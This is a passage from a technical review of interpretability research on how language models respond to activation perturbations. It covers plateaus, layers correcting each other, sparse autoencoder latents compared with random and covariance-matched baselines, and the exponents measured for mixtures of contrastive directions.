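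Wang and colleagues tested this by making models prefer one verb form over another, such as "runs" over "run". They compared methods at the same change in the verb's probability and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed relative to one another. These side effects were smaller with their method than with existing ones, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small and 1.8 to 3.6 in the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the metric, they also tested a version of their method that replaces $G$ with ordinary distance. Using $G$ made the least difference in the smallest model, GPT-2 Small, where it reduced side effects by a median factor of 1.3, compared with 1.8 on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 on Qwen3-8B.

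Like any local slope, $G$ can miss a distant plateau boundary. Suppose the response in the earlier tanh example shifts the difference between two logits that start out equal. For a step to $x = 1$, the formula predicts a KL divergence of about 0.0000004, but the actual value is 0.43, about a million times as large. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by taking several steps and recomputing $G$ after each one. In the larger models, this would take too much computation, so they keep the Jacobian fixed.

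The metric could still help test the difference between real and random starting points. If natural activations lie on plateaus, random directions around them should have smaller effects, as measured by $G$, than random directions around synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance. Mudarisov and colleagues measured $G$ only around activations from real text.

### Layers that undo each other's work

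Earlier research found that when researchers disable part of a model, later parts often make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for opposition between layers when nothing is disabled.

They recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream and computed the cosine between the additions of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the additions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05 or below −0.05. The additions of layers farther apart were roughly perpendicular or reinforced each other. The pattern was absent early in OLMo's training and began to appear by about a fifth of the way through.

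A negative cosine isn't enough to show that a layer corrects deviations. A layer could always add the same vector, and that vector could point against the previous layer's addition, yet any deviation would pass through unchanged. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tends to erase what is already in the stream, but that alone doesn't show that these layers correct deviations.

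Patrawala and colleagues therefore scaled one layer's addition to between zero and twice its normal size and watched the next layer. The next layer opposed larger additions more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. When they removed the addition completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the removed addition, which resembles self-repair. This was clearest early in the network. Beyond twice the normal size, the correction began to weaken, so it has a limited range, as a plateau does.

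Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian $J$ of what the next layer writes to find out which parts of an addition that layer removes. For a unit vector $v$, $v^{\top}Jv$ is the change in what the layer writes along $v$ per unit of a small deviation along $v$. If the value is −1, the layer removes the deviation along that direction completely, and if it is 0.5, the layer enlarges it by half. They obtained these values as eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix $\tfrac12(J + J^{\top})$.

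In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Patrawala and colleagues picked out the 50 directions along which the previous layer's addition was largest, which accounted for a little over 15% of its variance. Among these, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5 when the two layers opposed each other, and around 0 when they didn't. The next layer therefore removes some parts of the addition and strengthens others. Error correction would need this kind of selectivity, though nothing shows that the removed parts are noise.

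The calculation tracks only the deviation along $v$. If the layer removes a deviation of size 1 along $v$ and adds one of size 0.8 at right angles to it, the total deviation shrinks by only a fifth. Combining these numbers with the full size of the response would show how much the deviation actually shrinks.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, with more context from attention, removes those that don't fit. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They haven't tested this. If they are right, much of the opposition is part of the ordinary computation and has little to do with correcting errors.

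A stronger reason to doubt that this mechanism explains plateaus is that GPT-2, the model with the most detailed evidence for plateaus, doesn't show opposition between neighbouring layers. Microsoft's Phi models don't show it either. Such opposition therefore isn't necessary for plateaus, though it could contribute to them in newer models.

The findings also seem hard to reconcile with the path angles in the trajectory study. A cosine of −0.2 between successive additions corresponds to a turn of about 1.8 radians, but Pandey and colleagues report averages of 0.27 to 0.71 radians for rewordings and reasoning prompts in Qwen2.5, a close relative of Qwen2. Averaging over tokens might explain the gap, since it keeps what all positions share. Until someone computes both measures on the same activations, the smaller angles are weak evidence of smooth paths.

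### Can a model suppress noise and still detect it?

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, found that models can often detect these perturbations, which one might not expect if layers remove small deviations. They tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, making this one of the few relevant experiments on models larger than 9 billion.

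They showed each model two sentences and perturbed the activations of only one. At every token of that sentence and in every layer, they either added Gaussian noise to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks or set random entries to zero (dropout). The model then had to say which sentence had been perturbed. With enough noise or dropout, all eight models reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%.

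The perturbation might have drawn the models towards the disturbed sentence, whatever the question. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model had a range of noise strengths at which it could locate the perturbation and still answered more than 95% of the easy questions correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, this range ran from a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.010. Below the range, most models located the noise no better than chance.

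The same noise can therefore leave one answer unchanged and determine another. This is consistent with the evidence for plateaus, because a plateau depends on the prompt and the measured output. A deviation may lie in a direction that matters for the question about the noise but not for the question about animals. Accuracy counts only the most likely answer, so the logits may already have shifted at low strengths, where accuracy is at chance and looks like the flat part of a response curve.

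The results do conflict with the stronger claim that the layers erase small perturbations before anything can respond to them. When Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed only the first third of the layers, the models located the perturbation slightly better than when every layer was perturbed, so some trace of it must have survived the remaining two thirds. The trace may have survived outside the disturbed sentence. The question's tokens attend to that sentence in every layer, so they could have picked up the noise early, before later layers reduced it in the sentence itself.

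One way to distinguish these possibilities would be to add noise to a single layer and block attention from the question to the sentence until several layers later. If accuracy fell to chance, the layers in between would have removed the evidence. If accuracy stayed high, they would have left enough of the deviation for the model to use, even where the answers to ordinary questions didn't change.

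## Do sparse autoencoder features match the model's sensitivities?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions, called latents, that often correspond to recognizable concepts, but the model may not use them in its computation. One way to check is to perturb activations. If the model does use the latents, moving an activation along one of them should change the output more than moving it the same distance in an unrelated direction. Activations built from latents should also have plateaus, as real activations do.

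Most of these tests date from 2024 and use GPT-2 small. Their outcome depends heavily on how the researchers chose the unrelated direction.

### Reconstructions against random errors

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with an SAE's approximations of them. Each SAE had 24,576 latents, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original as the SAE's approximation. Over 2 million tokens, the approximations changed the next-token predictions more than the random points did, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer.

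One possible cause of the gap was that the L1 penalty makes SAE reconstructions too short, but correcting for length didn't close it. Another was that SAE errors, unlike random ones, reinforce one another at neighbouring tokens. Gurnee tested this by replacing the activation at a single token, and the divergence was still more than twice as large as with a random error. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on attention head outputs, with ratios between 0.9 and 1.7.

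The errors also varied a lot from token to token. Gurnee compared individual reconstructions at layer 6 with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, while others did far more.

In a comment under the post, a researcher behind the theory of computation in superposition suggested that the result might be evidence for SAEs. They argued that if the latents are true features, the SAE's errors are concentrated on a few features and can push them over a threshold, while the model's error correction removes a random error of the same length. Gurnee replied that every reconstruction should then be unusually damaging, but the damage varied. Another commenter proposed that SAEs miss some features entirely, which Gurnee thought likely. Others suspected that the baseline was misleading, because the random errors were isotropic and so lay mostly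 in directions to which the model hardly responds.

### Directions that erase the original

Lee and Heimersheim followed up on the last suspicion in a NeurIPS workshop paper. They compared five kinds of direction. Here $h$ is the activation under test, "real" activations come from other text, and "cov" vectors are drawn at random from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

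| Name | Direction |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | any direction, with equal probability |
| Cov-random difference | $h^{\text{cov}} - h$ |
| Real difference | $h^{\text{real}} - h$ |
| Cov-random mixture | $h^{\text{cov}}_1 - h^{\text{cov}}_2$ |
| Real mixture | $h^{\text{real}}_1 - h^{\text{real}}_2$ |

Heimersheim's original experiments on sensitive directions used the two differences. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way along a difference gives

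$$h + t\,(h^{\text{real}} - h) = (1-t)\,h + t\,h^{\text{real}}$$

so the perturbation fades out the original activation as it adds the new one. A mixture adds something new and leaves the original in place. SAE latents do the same, which makes mixtures the fairer comparison for them.

Rotating the activation at constant length doesn't avoid the problem. Near the start of GPT-2 small, activations are about 56 units long and about 40 units apart, so the cosine between them is roughly 0.75 and they share a large component. Rotating one activation towards another mostly keeps this shared component and replaces what was specific to the first.

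Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the stream entering layer 6 by up to 101 units. Two real activations there are typically 82 units apart. The differences raised the average KL divergence more than the mixtures did. Real differences had a larger effect than cov-random differences, as in the original experiments, but real and cov-random mixtures had almost the same effect. Both kinds of mixture had a larger effect than isotropic directions. In a longer post on the experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) adds that the gap between differences and mixtures also appeared at layer 2, but was minimal when he measured L2 distance at layer 11 instead of KL divergence.

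Gurnee's result no longer looks pathological when mixtures are the baseline. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE reconstructions do much more damage than isotropic errors of the same size. But errors along mixtures did about as much damage as the reconstructions, particularly at layer 6. At other layers, the reconstructions sometimes did more damage than cov-random mixtures and sometimes less, for unknown reasons.

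Uneven variance alone could easily produce a factor of 4.5. In the earlier illustration with 50 high-variance dimensions, a covariance-matched step goes nearly four times as far within those dimensions as an isotropic step. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so it would be about 14 times as large.

SAE errors are partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly do poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) found that adding KL divergence to the training objective for only the last 25 million tokens removed 20 to 50% of the increase in prediction loss that reconstructions cause. Other kinds of fine-tuning helped about as much, and combining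 them gave no additional benefit, which suggests that they all correct the same error. Although their reconstructions were more faithful, the fine-tuned SAEs did better on some benchmarks of latent quality and worse on others.

### Pushing along one latent at a time

Jack Lindsey tested individual latents in an April 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On tokens where a latent was active, he either set its strength to zero or doubled it, and measured how much the model's prediction loss increased. He compared the increases with those from other perturbations of the same size and concluded that the model responds to latents more than expected by chance. He called the results preliminary and noted that isotropic noise is arguably a weak baseline. Only one layer remained after the perturbation,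 which left little room for a plateau to form.

Removing a latent had a much greater effect than doubling it. Both changes move the activation the same distance along the same line, in opposite directions, so uneven variance can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the next layer responds mainly to whether a feature is present, and less to its strength. The result agrees with Lee and Heimersheim's finding about differences and mixtures, where taking away something the activation already contained also had the larger effect.

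Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along SAE latents that were not active in the text. They tested SAEs with different values of L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Latents from every SAE had more effect than isotropic directions. Some had more effect than cov-random mixtures and others had less, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Latents had more effect when the SAE's L0 was lower.

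This dependence on L0 makes it hard to claim that SAEs in general recover the model's features, because the model was the same in every comparison and only the SAE changed. One reading is that sparser SAEs come closer to the true features. Lee mentions a more mundane possibility, that the latents of sparser SAEs align better with the directions in which activations vary most. This may happen because using latents for those directions is especially useful when an SAE can use only a few per token. Comparing each latent with random directions of equal variance would help distinguish the two explanations.

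The researchers also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, not only to reconstruct the activation. One version minimizes the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions from the reconstruction. A second version also penalizes errors in later layers. Because this training accounts for how the model uses an activation, it might help these SAEs find more influential directions.

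Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did not match the model's sensitivities when Lee and Heimersheim compared an ordinary SAE (L0 of 30.9) with two end-to-end SAEs (27.5 and 31.4), using perturbations of 20, 40 and 61 units. Latents from the end-to-end SAE that uses only KL divergence had the least effect. Latents from the other end-to-end SAE had less effect than ordinary SAE latents at short distances, but the gap narrowed at longer distances. Equal L0 may not make the comparison fair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of latents.

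Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the weaker latents are closer to isotropic. An SAE that only has to preserve the predictions can produce a reconstruction far from the original activation, as long as the difference has little effect on later layers. Their other measurements fit this explanation. When they extended the reconstruction errors of end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50 units and then rose steeply, while the curves for ordinary SAEs stayed close to those for cov-random mixtures.

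All of these comparisons use the mean KL divergence, which can't show whether individual curves have a plateau. Lee and Heimersheim note that the pattern was less clear-cut in the individual curves they examined.

### Slopes instead of finite steps

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, used derivatives instead of finite perturbations. They took the gradient of GPT-2's prediction loss with respect to an activation and used it to compute the slope of the loss along isotropic random directions, covariance-adjusted random directions and differences between real activations. From layer 3 onwards, the slopes were significantly steeper along the real differences than along either kind of random direction.

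At first sight this contradicts Lee and Heimersheim, who found hardly any gap between real and cov-random mixtures at layer 6. The two measures are closely related for very small perturbations. If $g_v$ is the gradient of the loss when the next token is $v$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \sum_v p(v)\,(g_v\cdot\delta)^2$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's own probability for the token and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The KL divergence is thus half the average squared slope, multiplied by the squared length of the perturbation. Steeper slopes should normally produce a larger divergence, at least at first. The gap could disappear at larger distances, where the gradient no longer describes the response. It could also come from the averaging, because Olmo and colleagues compared average absolute slopes on real next tokens, and a few large values affect an average of squares much more. Measuring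 both quantities along the same directions would settle it.

Olmo and colleagues conclude that the output is especially sensitive along feature directions, but the directions they tested were differences between activations. If features are linear, each difference combines many features, so the result doesn't show whether the output is especially sensitive along any single latent's direction.

They also found that the length of a random perturbation poorly predicts its effect. In the outputs of MLP blocks, the effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on direction. Ordinary SAE training penalizes all errors of the same length equally, so the SAE can leave out a small but influential part of the activation. Their alternative, the gradient SAE, is also trained on reconstruction error but selects latents partly by their estimated effect on the loss.

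At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, adding a latent from a gradient SAE raised the probability of the tokens associated with that latent over five times as much, on average, as adding one from a standard SAE. The most influential latents of the two SAEs were about equally strong, but the gradient SAE had a higher average because fewer of its latents had no effect. So information about the output can help an SAE find influential directions, even though the end-to-end SAEs showed no such advantage. But the gradient SAE selects latents for their influence, so that influence isn't independent evidence that the model computes with them.

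### Building activations from latents

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* tests whole combinations of latents. Giglemiani and colleagues first examined how an SAE near the start of GPT-2 small represents real activations. A real activation had about 21 active latents, with the strongest contributing about 49% of the total strength and the second strongest about 10%. The active latents tended to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29.

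They then built synthetic activations according to three recipes, each starting from the latents of a real activation and keeping their strengths:

- The random recipe replaces every active latent with an arbitrary one.
- The frequency recipe replaces each active latent with one that is active about equally often in ordinary text.
- The structured recipe replaces the strongest latent with one of similar frequency whose cosine with the original is close to 0.42, the average cosine between two real activations after subtracting the SAE's bias. It then chooses the other latents so that each has the same cosine with the new strongest latent as its predecessor had with the old one.

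For the sensitivity test, the researchers moved real activations towards each kind of target in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the L2 distance in the last layer rose most steeply. They did this twice, first with steps of 0.5 units and then with steps of 1% of the distance to the target. They compared the results with those for real targets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

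| Target | Steepest step, fixed length | KS | Steepest step, % of path | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| Covariance-matched random vector | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 |
| Random recipe | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
| Frequency recipe | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
| Structured recipe | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |

With steps of fixed length, the structured recipe came much closer to real activations than the others. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents", and that the frequency of the strongest latent, the latents' relative strengths and the cosines between them all matter.

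The percentages weaken this conclusion. Targets from the frequency recipe lie farther from the starting point than those from the structured recipe, so a walk with fixed steps reaches the halfway point later. Once the researchers corrected for distance, the structured recipe lost most of its advantage. They write that the random recipe again did worst of the three, but in their table its mean and KS statistic are the closest to those for real targets. Much of the structured recipe's success therefore seems to come from placing the target at a realistic distance. All three recipes still resemble real activations more closely than covariance-matched random vectors do. Every path in this test also erases the starting activation, so the test would be worth repeating with mixtures.

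### Synthetic activations without plateaus

For the plateau test, Giglemiani and colleagues moved the synthetic activations towards random vectors and recorded the step at which the L2 distance in the last layer passed 20. Real activations had the flattest surroundings. Activations from the structured recipe had surroundings no flatter than those of covariance-matched random vectors, and activations from the frequency recipe had less flat surroundings than either.

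In Hänni and colleagues' theoretical construction for error correction, each layer corrects errors in every feature separately, so any sufficiently sparse combination of true features should have a plateau, even if it never occurs in text. If the latents were true features at realistic strengths, even the frequency recipe should work. Its failure suggests that the latents aren't the features, that their strengths don't transfer from one latent to another, or that the model is stable only around combinations that occur in real text. Lawrence Chan's objection to the first plateau experiments predicts the last explanation, since training only requires the model to behave well on real inputs.

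The recipes are crude because they ignore which latents usually occur together and don't closely reproduce the cosines among a real activation's latents. One latent supplies half of the total strength, so replacing it with another and choosing the rest by their angles could produce a nonsensical combination, such as one word's token in another word's context.

Giglemiani and colleagues also tested the SAE's reconstructions of real activations and found that these did have plateaus. As targets in the sensitivity test, the reconstructions were almost indistinguishable from the originals, with a KS statistic of 0.02 for steps of fixed length. So a sum of latents can have a plateau if the latents and their strengths come from a real activation. This suggests that reconstruction error doesn't explain the missing plateaus, but it is little evidence about the latents' directions, because a reconstruction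 lies close to the original, and any approximation well inside the original's plateau will share much of that plateau.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values did as well as fully trained SAEs, and sometimes better, on prediction loss and KL divergence. SAEs with fixed random directions were only modestly worse. If nearly random directions can rebuild activations this well, their reconstructions would probably have plateaus too.

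### When a latent fails the test

We would expect a weak response along a latent if the SAE had learned the wrong direction, but a true feature could also produce one if the comparison is unfair. Covariance-matched directions favour features that are common as well as strong. Suppose one feature is present on half of all tokens at strength 1, and another on one token in 10,000 at strength 10. The first has a variance of 0.25 and the second only 0.01, so a covariance-matched direction will contain much more of the first. A step of 10 units gives the rare feature its normal strength but the common one ten times its normal strength. The rare feature could easily look less important, even if the model uses it whenever it appears.

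Some true features may also have little influence on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that track patterns in the input from latents that have a recognizable effect on the output, and reports that few latents do both well. For example, a latent for "this word is inside a quotation" might accurately describe what the model represents but have little effect when added to an unrelated sentence. Conversely, a direction can have a strong effect without representing a single concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs across three model sizes and found that those with more interpretable latents were only slightly more useful for steering.

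If the SAE has instead missed part of the activation, its individual latents can all be correct. Their effects should then look normal, while the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions because it lacks the missing part. To help distinguish this from wrong latent directions, researchers could add the linearly predictable half of the error back to the reconstruction and see whether the predictions recover.

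Newer tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters haven't settled the question. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) found that latents mostly behave like random directions, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found modest evidence that Gemma 2 9B responds to them differently than to random ones. The 2024 experiments lacked a positive control, a direction that researchers have independent grounds to regard as a feature. Without one, researchers couldn't tell how strong a response to expect from a true feature, or whether the test would detect such a feature at all. Lee listed the search for such a direction among the next steps.

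## Sensitivity along feature directions and their mixtures

The SAE experiments of 2024 lacked a positive control. Contrastive directions are the obvious candidates for one, because the researcher chooses the concept in advance. A preliminary research post from March 2026 compared contrastive directions with SAE latents and random directions in three models. In June, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a preprint with a stricter test, which measures whether a model responds more strongly to a candidate feature than to a mixture of two candidates.

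### Contrastive directions leave the plateau early

The March post uses three contrasts: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. The researchers computed each direction from thirty matched prompts per class. They then took ten new prompts from one class, such as English sentences, and rotated their last-token activations towards the other class at constant length. They did this at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 of Qwen 3 1.7B, and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer.

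For comparison, they rotated the same activations along the ten SAE latents most active on each prompt. They also rotated them along differences between the activations of unrelated web texts, which are a stronger baseline than isotropic noise.

The contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than either alternative. Most SAE latents behaved like random directions, even when the researchers picked them at random from the SAE's dictionary or picked ones that respond to the opposite class. The pattern held when they added vectors instead of rotating, and when they measured KL divergence or cosine distance. Starting at layer 8 of Gemma weakened the plateaus but left a clear gap.

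Leaving the plateau also seems to coincide with a change in the model's output. In a comment on the post, Ferreira da Silva reports that rotating Qwen 3's activations from English towards Mandarin had its greatest effect at about 20 degrees, where some 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin. The text began to change at about the angle where the response curve left zero. For comparison, *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that in three models, a one-letter typo rotated the activation at the affected token by an average of between 43 and 56 degrees, with almost no change in length.

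An early break is still weak evidence for a feature. Language is one of the largest differences between texts, so activations may vary far more along the direction from English to Mandarin than along the typical difference between two web pages. A better test would not depend on each direction's baseline sensitivity.

### Rotating towards two directions at once

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim remove this dependence by comparing each pair of directions only with mixtures of that pair. They start from 30 "anchors", the last-token activations of five-token prompts from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The anchors have no special connection to the concepts under test. At layer 2, they rotate each anchor by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$ and record the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. The response curve $R(\alpha; d)$ is the median distance over the 30 anchors.

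The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this curve exceeds a threshold $T$. Each pair of directions has its own threshold, set at half the lower of the two peaks:

$$T = 0.5\cdot\min\left(\max_\alpha R(\alpha; d_1),\ \max_\alpha R(\alpha; d_2)\right)$$

With the threshold at half height, both directions are certain to reach it, and the plateau-breaking angle marks the middle of the rise, some way past the end of the flat part. The researchers first tried one threshold for all directions but abandoned it because sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured KL divergence. Some directions never reached the common threshold, and others crossed it almost immediately.

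To build mixtures, they make the two directions perpendicular to the activation and to each other, scale them to length one, and combine them:

$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; d_1 + \sin\varphi\; d_2$$

The mixture is the first direction alone at $\varphi = 0$, equal parts of both at 45 degrees, and the second direction alone at 90 degrees. Every mixture also has length one, so rotating the activation by $\alpha$ toward any of them moves it the same distance.

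In their worked example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim combine contrastive directions for wealth and gender in Gemma 2 9B. Both directions steer the model as intended. After the prompt "The other day I met someone who", a rotation of 30 degrees towards poverty produced text about a person with no money for food, 20 degrees towards feminine produced text about a girl with earrings, and 30 degrees towards a combination produced text about a homeless woman. They note that such steering doesn't establish that a direction is one of the model's features.

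### Measuring the cost of mixing

To summarize the plateau-breaking angles for all mixtures in one number, they assume that the response to a displacement $v$ has the form

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\right)$$

where the $f_i$ are privileged directions, the weights $w_i$ are their sensitivities and $F$ is some function of a single number. The exponent $p$ is what they want to know. Rotating by $\alpha$ moves the activation sideways by its length times $\sin\alpha$. If only $d_1$ and $d_2$ contribute to the sum, and they break the plateau alone at $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the angle $\alpha$ for a mixture satisfies

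$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

Dividing by $\sin\alpha_1$ and $\sin\alpha_2$ cancels the sensitivity of each direction, so a pair of very sensitive directions and a pair of insensitive ones can have the same $p$. If we plot the two fractions against each other, the curve is a circle for $p = 2$. For larger $p$ it is a superellipse, which bulges out from the circle towards the corners of a square.

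For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the two terms are the same and each must be one half. Solving for the angle gives

$$\sin\alpha = \sin\alpha_1\cdot 2^{\frac12-\frac1p}$$

Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees.

| Exponent $p$ | Angle at which the equal mixture breaks the plateau |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0° |
| 2.4 | 21.2° |
| 3 | 22.6° |
| 3.4 | 23.2° |
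| infinite | 28.9° |

With an infinite exponent, each direction has an independent threshold, and the plateau breaks only when the part of the rotation along one direction exceeds that direction's threshold. The wealth and gender pair had an exponent of 2.40, and the measured points lay 1.2% from the fitted curve on average. At the angles in the table, mixing the two directions delays the break by a little over one degree. This effect is detectable in the fit but modest, and far from the sharp thresholds in the theory of error correction.

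### A quadratic form runs out of directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim treat $p = 2$ as the dividing line because the sum is then a quadratic form, $v^{\top}Av$ with $A = \sum_i w_i f_i f_i^{\top}$. $A$ has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions, however many features it includes. Under superposition there are many more features than dimensions, so a quadratic form can't single out every feature.

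The problem already appears in a plane with three equally sensitive features, with 60 degrees between neighbouring lines. For $p = 2$, the sum is 1.5 in every direction, so the response can't be used to identify the feature directions. For $p = 6$, the sum is 1.03 along each feature and 0.84 halfway between two neighbouring features, so the directions can be identified.

An exponent above 2 doesn't guarantee this. In the same plane with $p = 3$, the sum is 1.25 along the features and 1.30 between them. Features can overlap less in high-dimensional spaces, but the exponent still limits how many can stand out. Suppose a space has 4,096 dimensions, with equally sensitive features in random directions and $p = 2.4$. A unit step along one feature contributes 1 to the sum through that feature. Its overlap with all the others contributes about 1 in total if there are 18,000 features and about 55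 if there are a million. With a million features, the feature would barely stand out from a random direction, so 2.4 is too low to make them all stand out if models use that many at once.

The researchers also argue that a quadratic form ($p = 2$) fails even without superposition, because a mixture of strong features can be more sensitive than a weak feature. This is true, but it is true at any exponent, since a direction very close to a strong feature is more sensitive than a sufficiently weak feature. The case against $p = 2$ therefore depends on the count of dimensions.

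Slope-based methods can't distinguish an exponent of $p = 2$ from one of $p = 2.4$. The pullback Fisher metric, for instance, is a quadratic form by construction, and almost any smooth response looks quadratic close enough to its starting point. Measuring an exponent above 2 therefore requires perturbations of finite size.

### Directions found by maximizing the response

One of the candidate types in the preprint comes from MELBO, a method that uses such finite perturbations. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduced the method. It adds a random vector of fixed length to the residual stream at an early layer, then uses gradient ascent to adjust the vector's direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Different random starts lead to different vectors, and the procedure needs no labelled prompts.

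Vectors that were too short had no effect, and vectors that were too long made the model write gibberish. For most of the examples Mack and Turner tried, some length in between produced fluent but clearly different text. When random vectors of the same length changed the output at all, the model mostly rephrased its usual answer. Mack and Turner concluded that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, later layers must use its direction.

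This looks like a search for the nearest edge of a plateau, as a commenter under the post suggested. If so, derivatives at the starting point should be a poor guide to where that edge is. Mack had tried the leading eigenvectors of the objective's matrix of second derivatives on one prompt in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. He found that they did nothing interesting at any length.

### Exponents for six kinds of direction

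Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured $p$ for three kinds of candidate feature and three baselines in Gemma 2 9B.

The 33 contrastive directions cover 14 concepts (such as tense, honesty and sentiment), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs, the researchers kept the 318 with a cosine below 0.1, because making two directions perpendicular distorts one of them when they overlap more than that. The SAE latents were the 33 most active over 10,000 web prompts, out of about 16,000 in the SAE.

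The baselines were isotropic random directions, principal components of real activations, and random-difference directions. A random-difference direction is the average of 30 differences between activations of randomly paired texts. It is constructed like a contrastive direction and inherits the covariance of real activations, but the pairs have no concept in common.

| Direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ |
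|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |

The contrastive interval lies well above all three baselines, and the SAE interval lies just above them. The MELBO interval overlaps with every baseline. If two directions each break the plateau at 20 degrees, the mean exponents imply that their equal mixture breaks it at 21.3 degrees for contrastive directions, 20.9 for SAE latents, 20.7 for MELBO and 20.1 to 20.2 for the baselines.

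The MELBO result is also weaker because the method looks for peaks in the response. Moving away from one of its vectors therefore tends to lower the response, even if the peak is an accident of the network. If the response were exactly quadratic, this selection would still give $p = 2$, but any other unevenness in the response could raise the exponent. The contrastive directions are better evidence because they were not chosen for their sensitivity.

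Random directions should give a value near 2 whether or not the model privileges features. Each random direction overlaps slightly with thousands of features, and so does any mixture of two. They all spread the perturbation about equally thinly across features, so mixing does not reduce sensitivity. The informative comparison in the table is between the candidates and the baselines.

### Tilting, other settings and other models

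If contrastive directions are close to true features, tilting them away from those features should lower the exponent. The researchers tilted both members of 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, using four random targets for each. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0, the value reached when the random directions had completely replaced the original ones.

They also varied the set-up:

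- They added the vectors without holding length constant.
- They perturbed layers 5, 10 and 20, measured at layers 30 and 35, and changed the token position.
- They replaced L2 distance with cosine distance or KL divergence.
- They halved and doubled the threshold.
- They took anchors from English and Chinese Wikipedia and from computer code.
- They repeated the test in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B.

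Across all of these, the mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. The result for SAE latents comes only from Gemma.

### A toy network with known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the researchers checked the method on a small network that Dmitry Vaintrob described in January 2026. Each input combines random noise with two active features out of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. The network has to remove the noise with only 1,024 neurons. Its weights are random, and fitting adjusts just two numbers, an input gain and an output scale. Each neuron applies $\tanh^3$, which turns an input of 0.1 into about 0.001 and so suppresses small signals.

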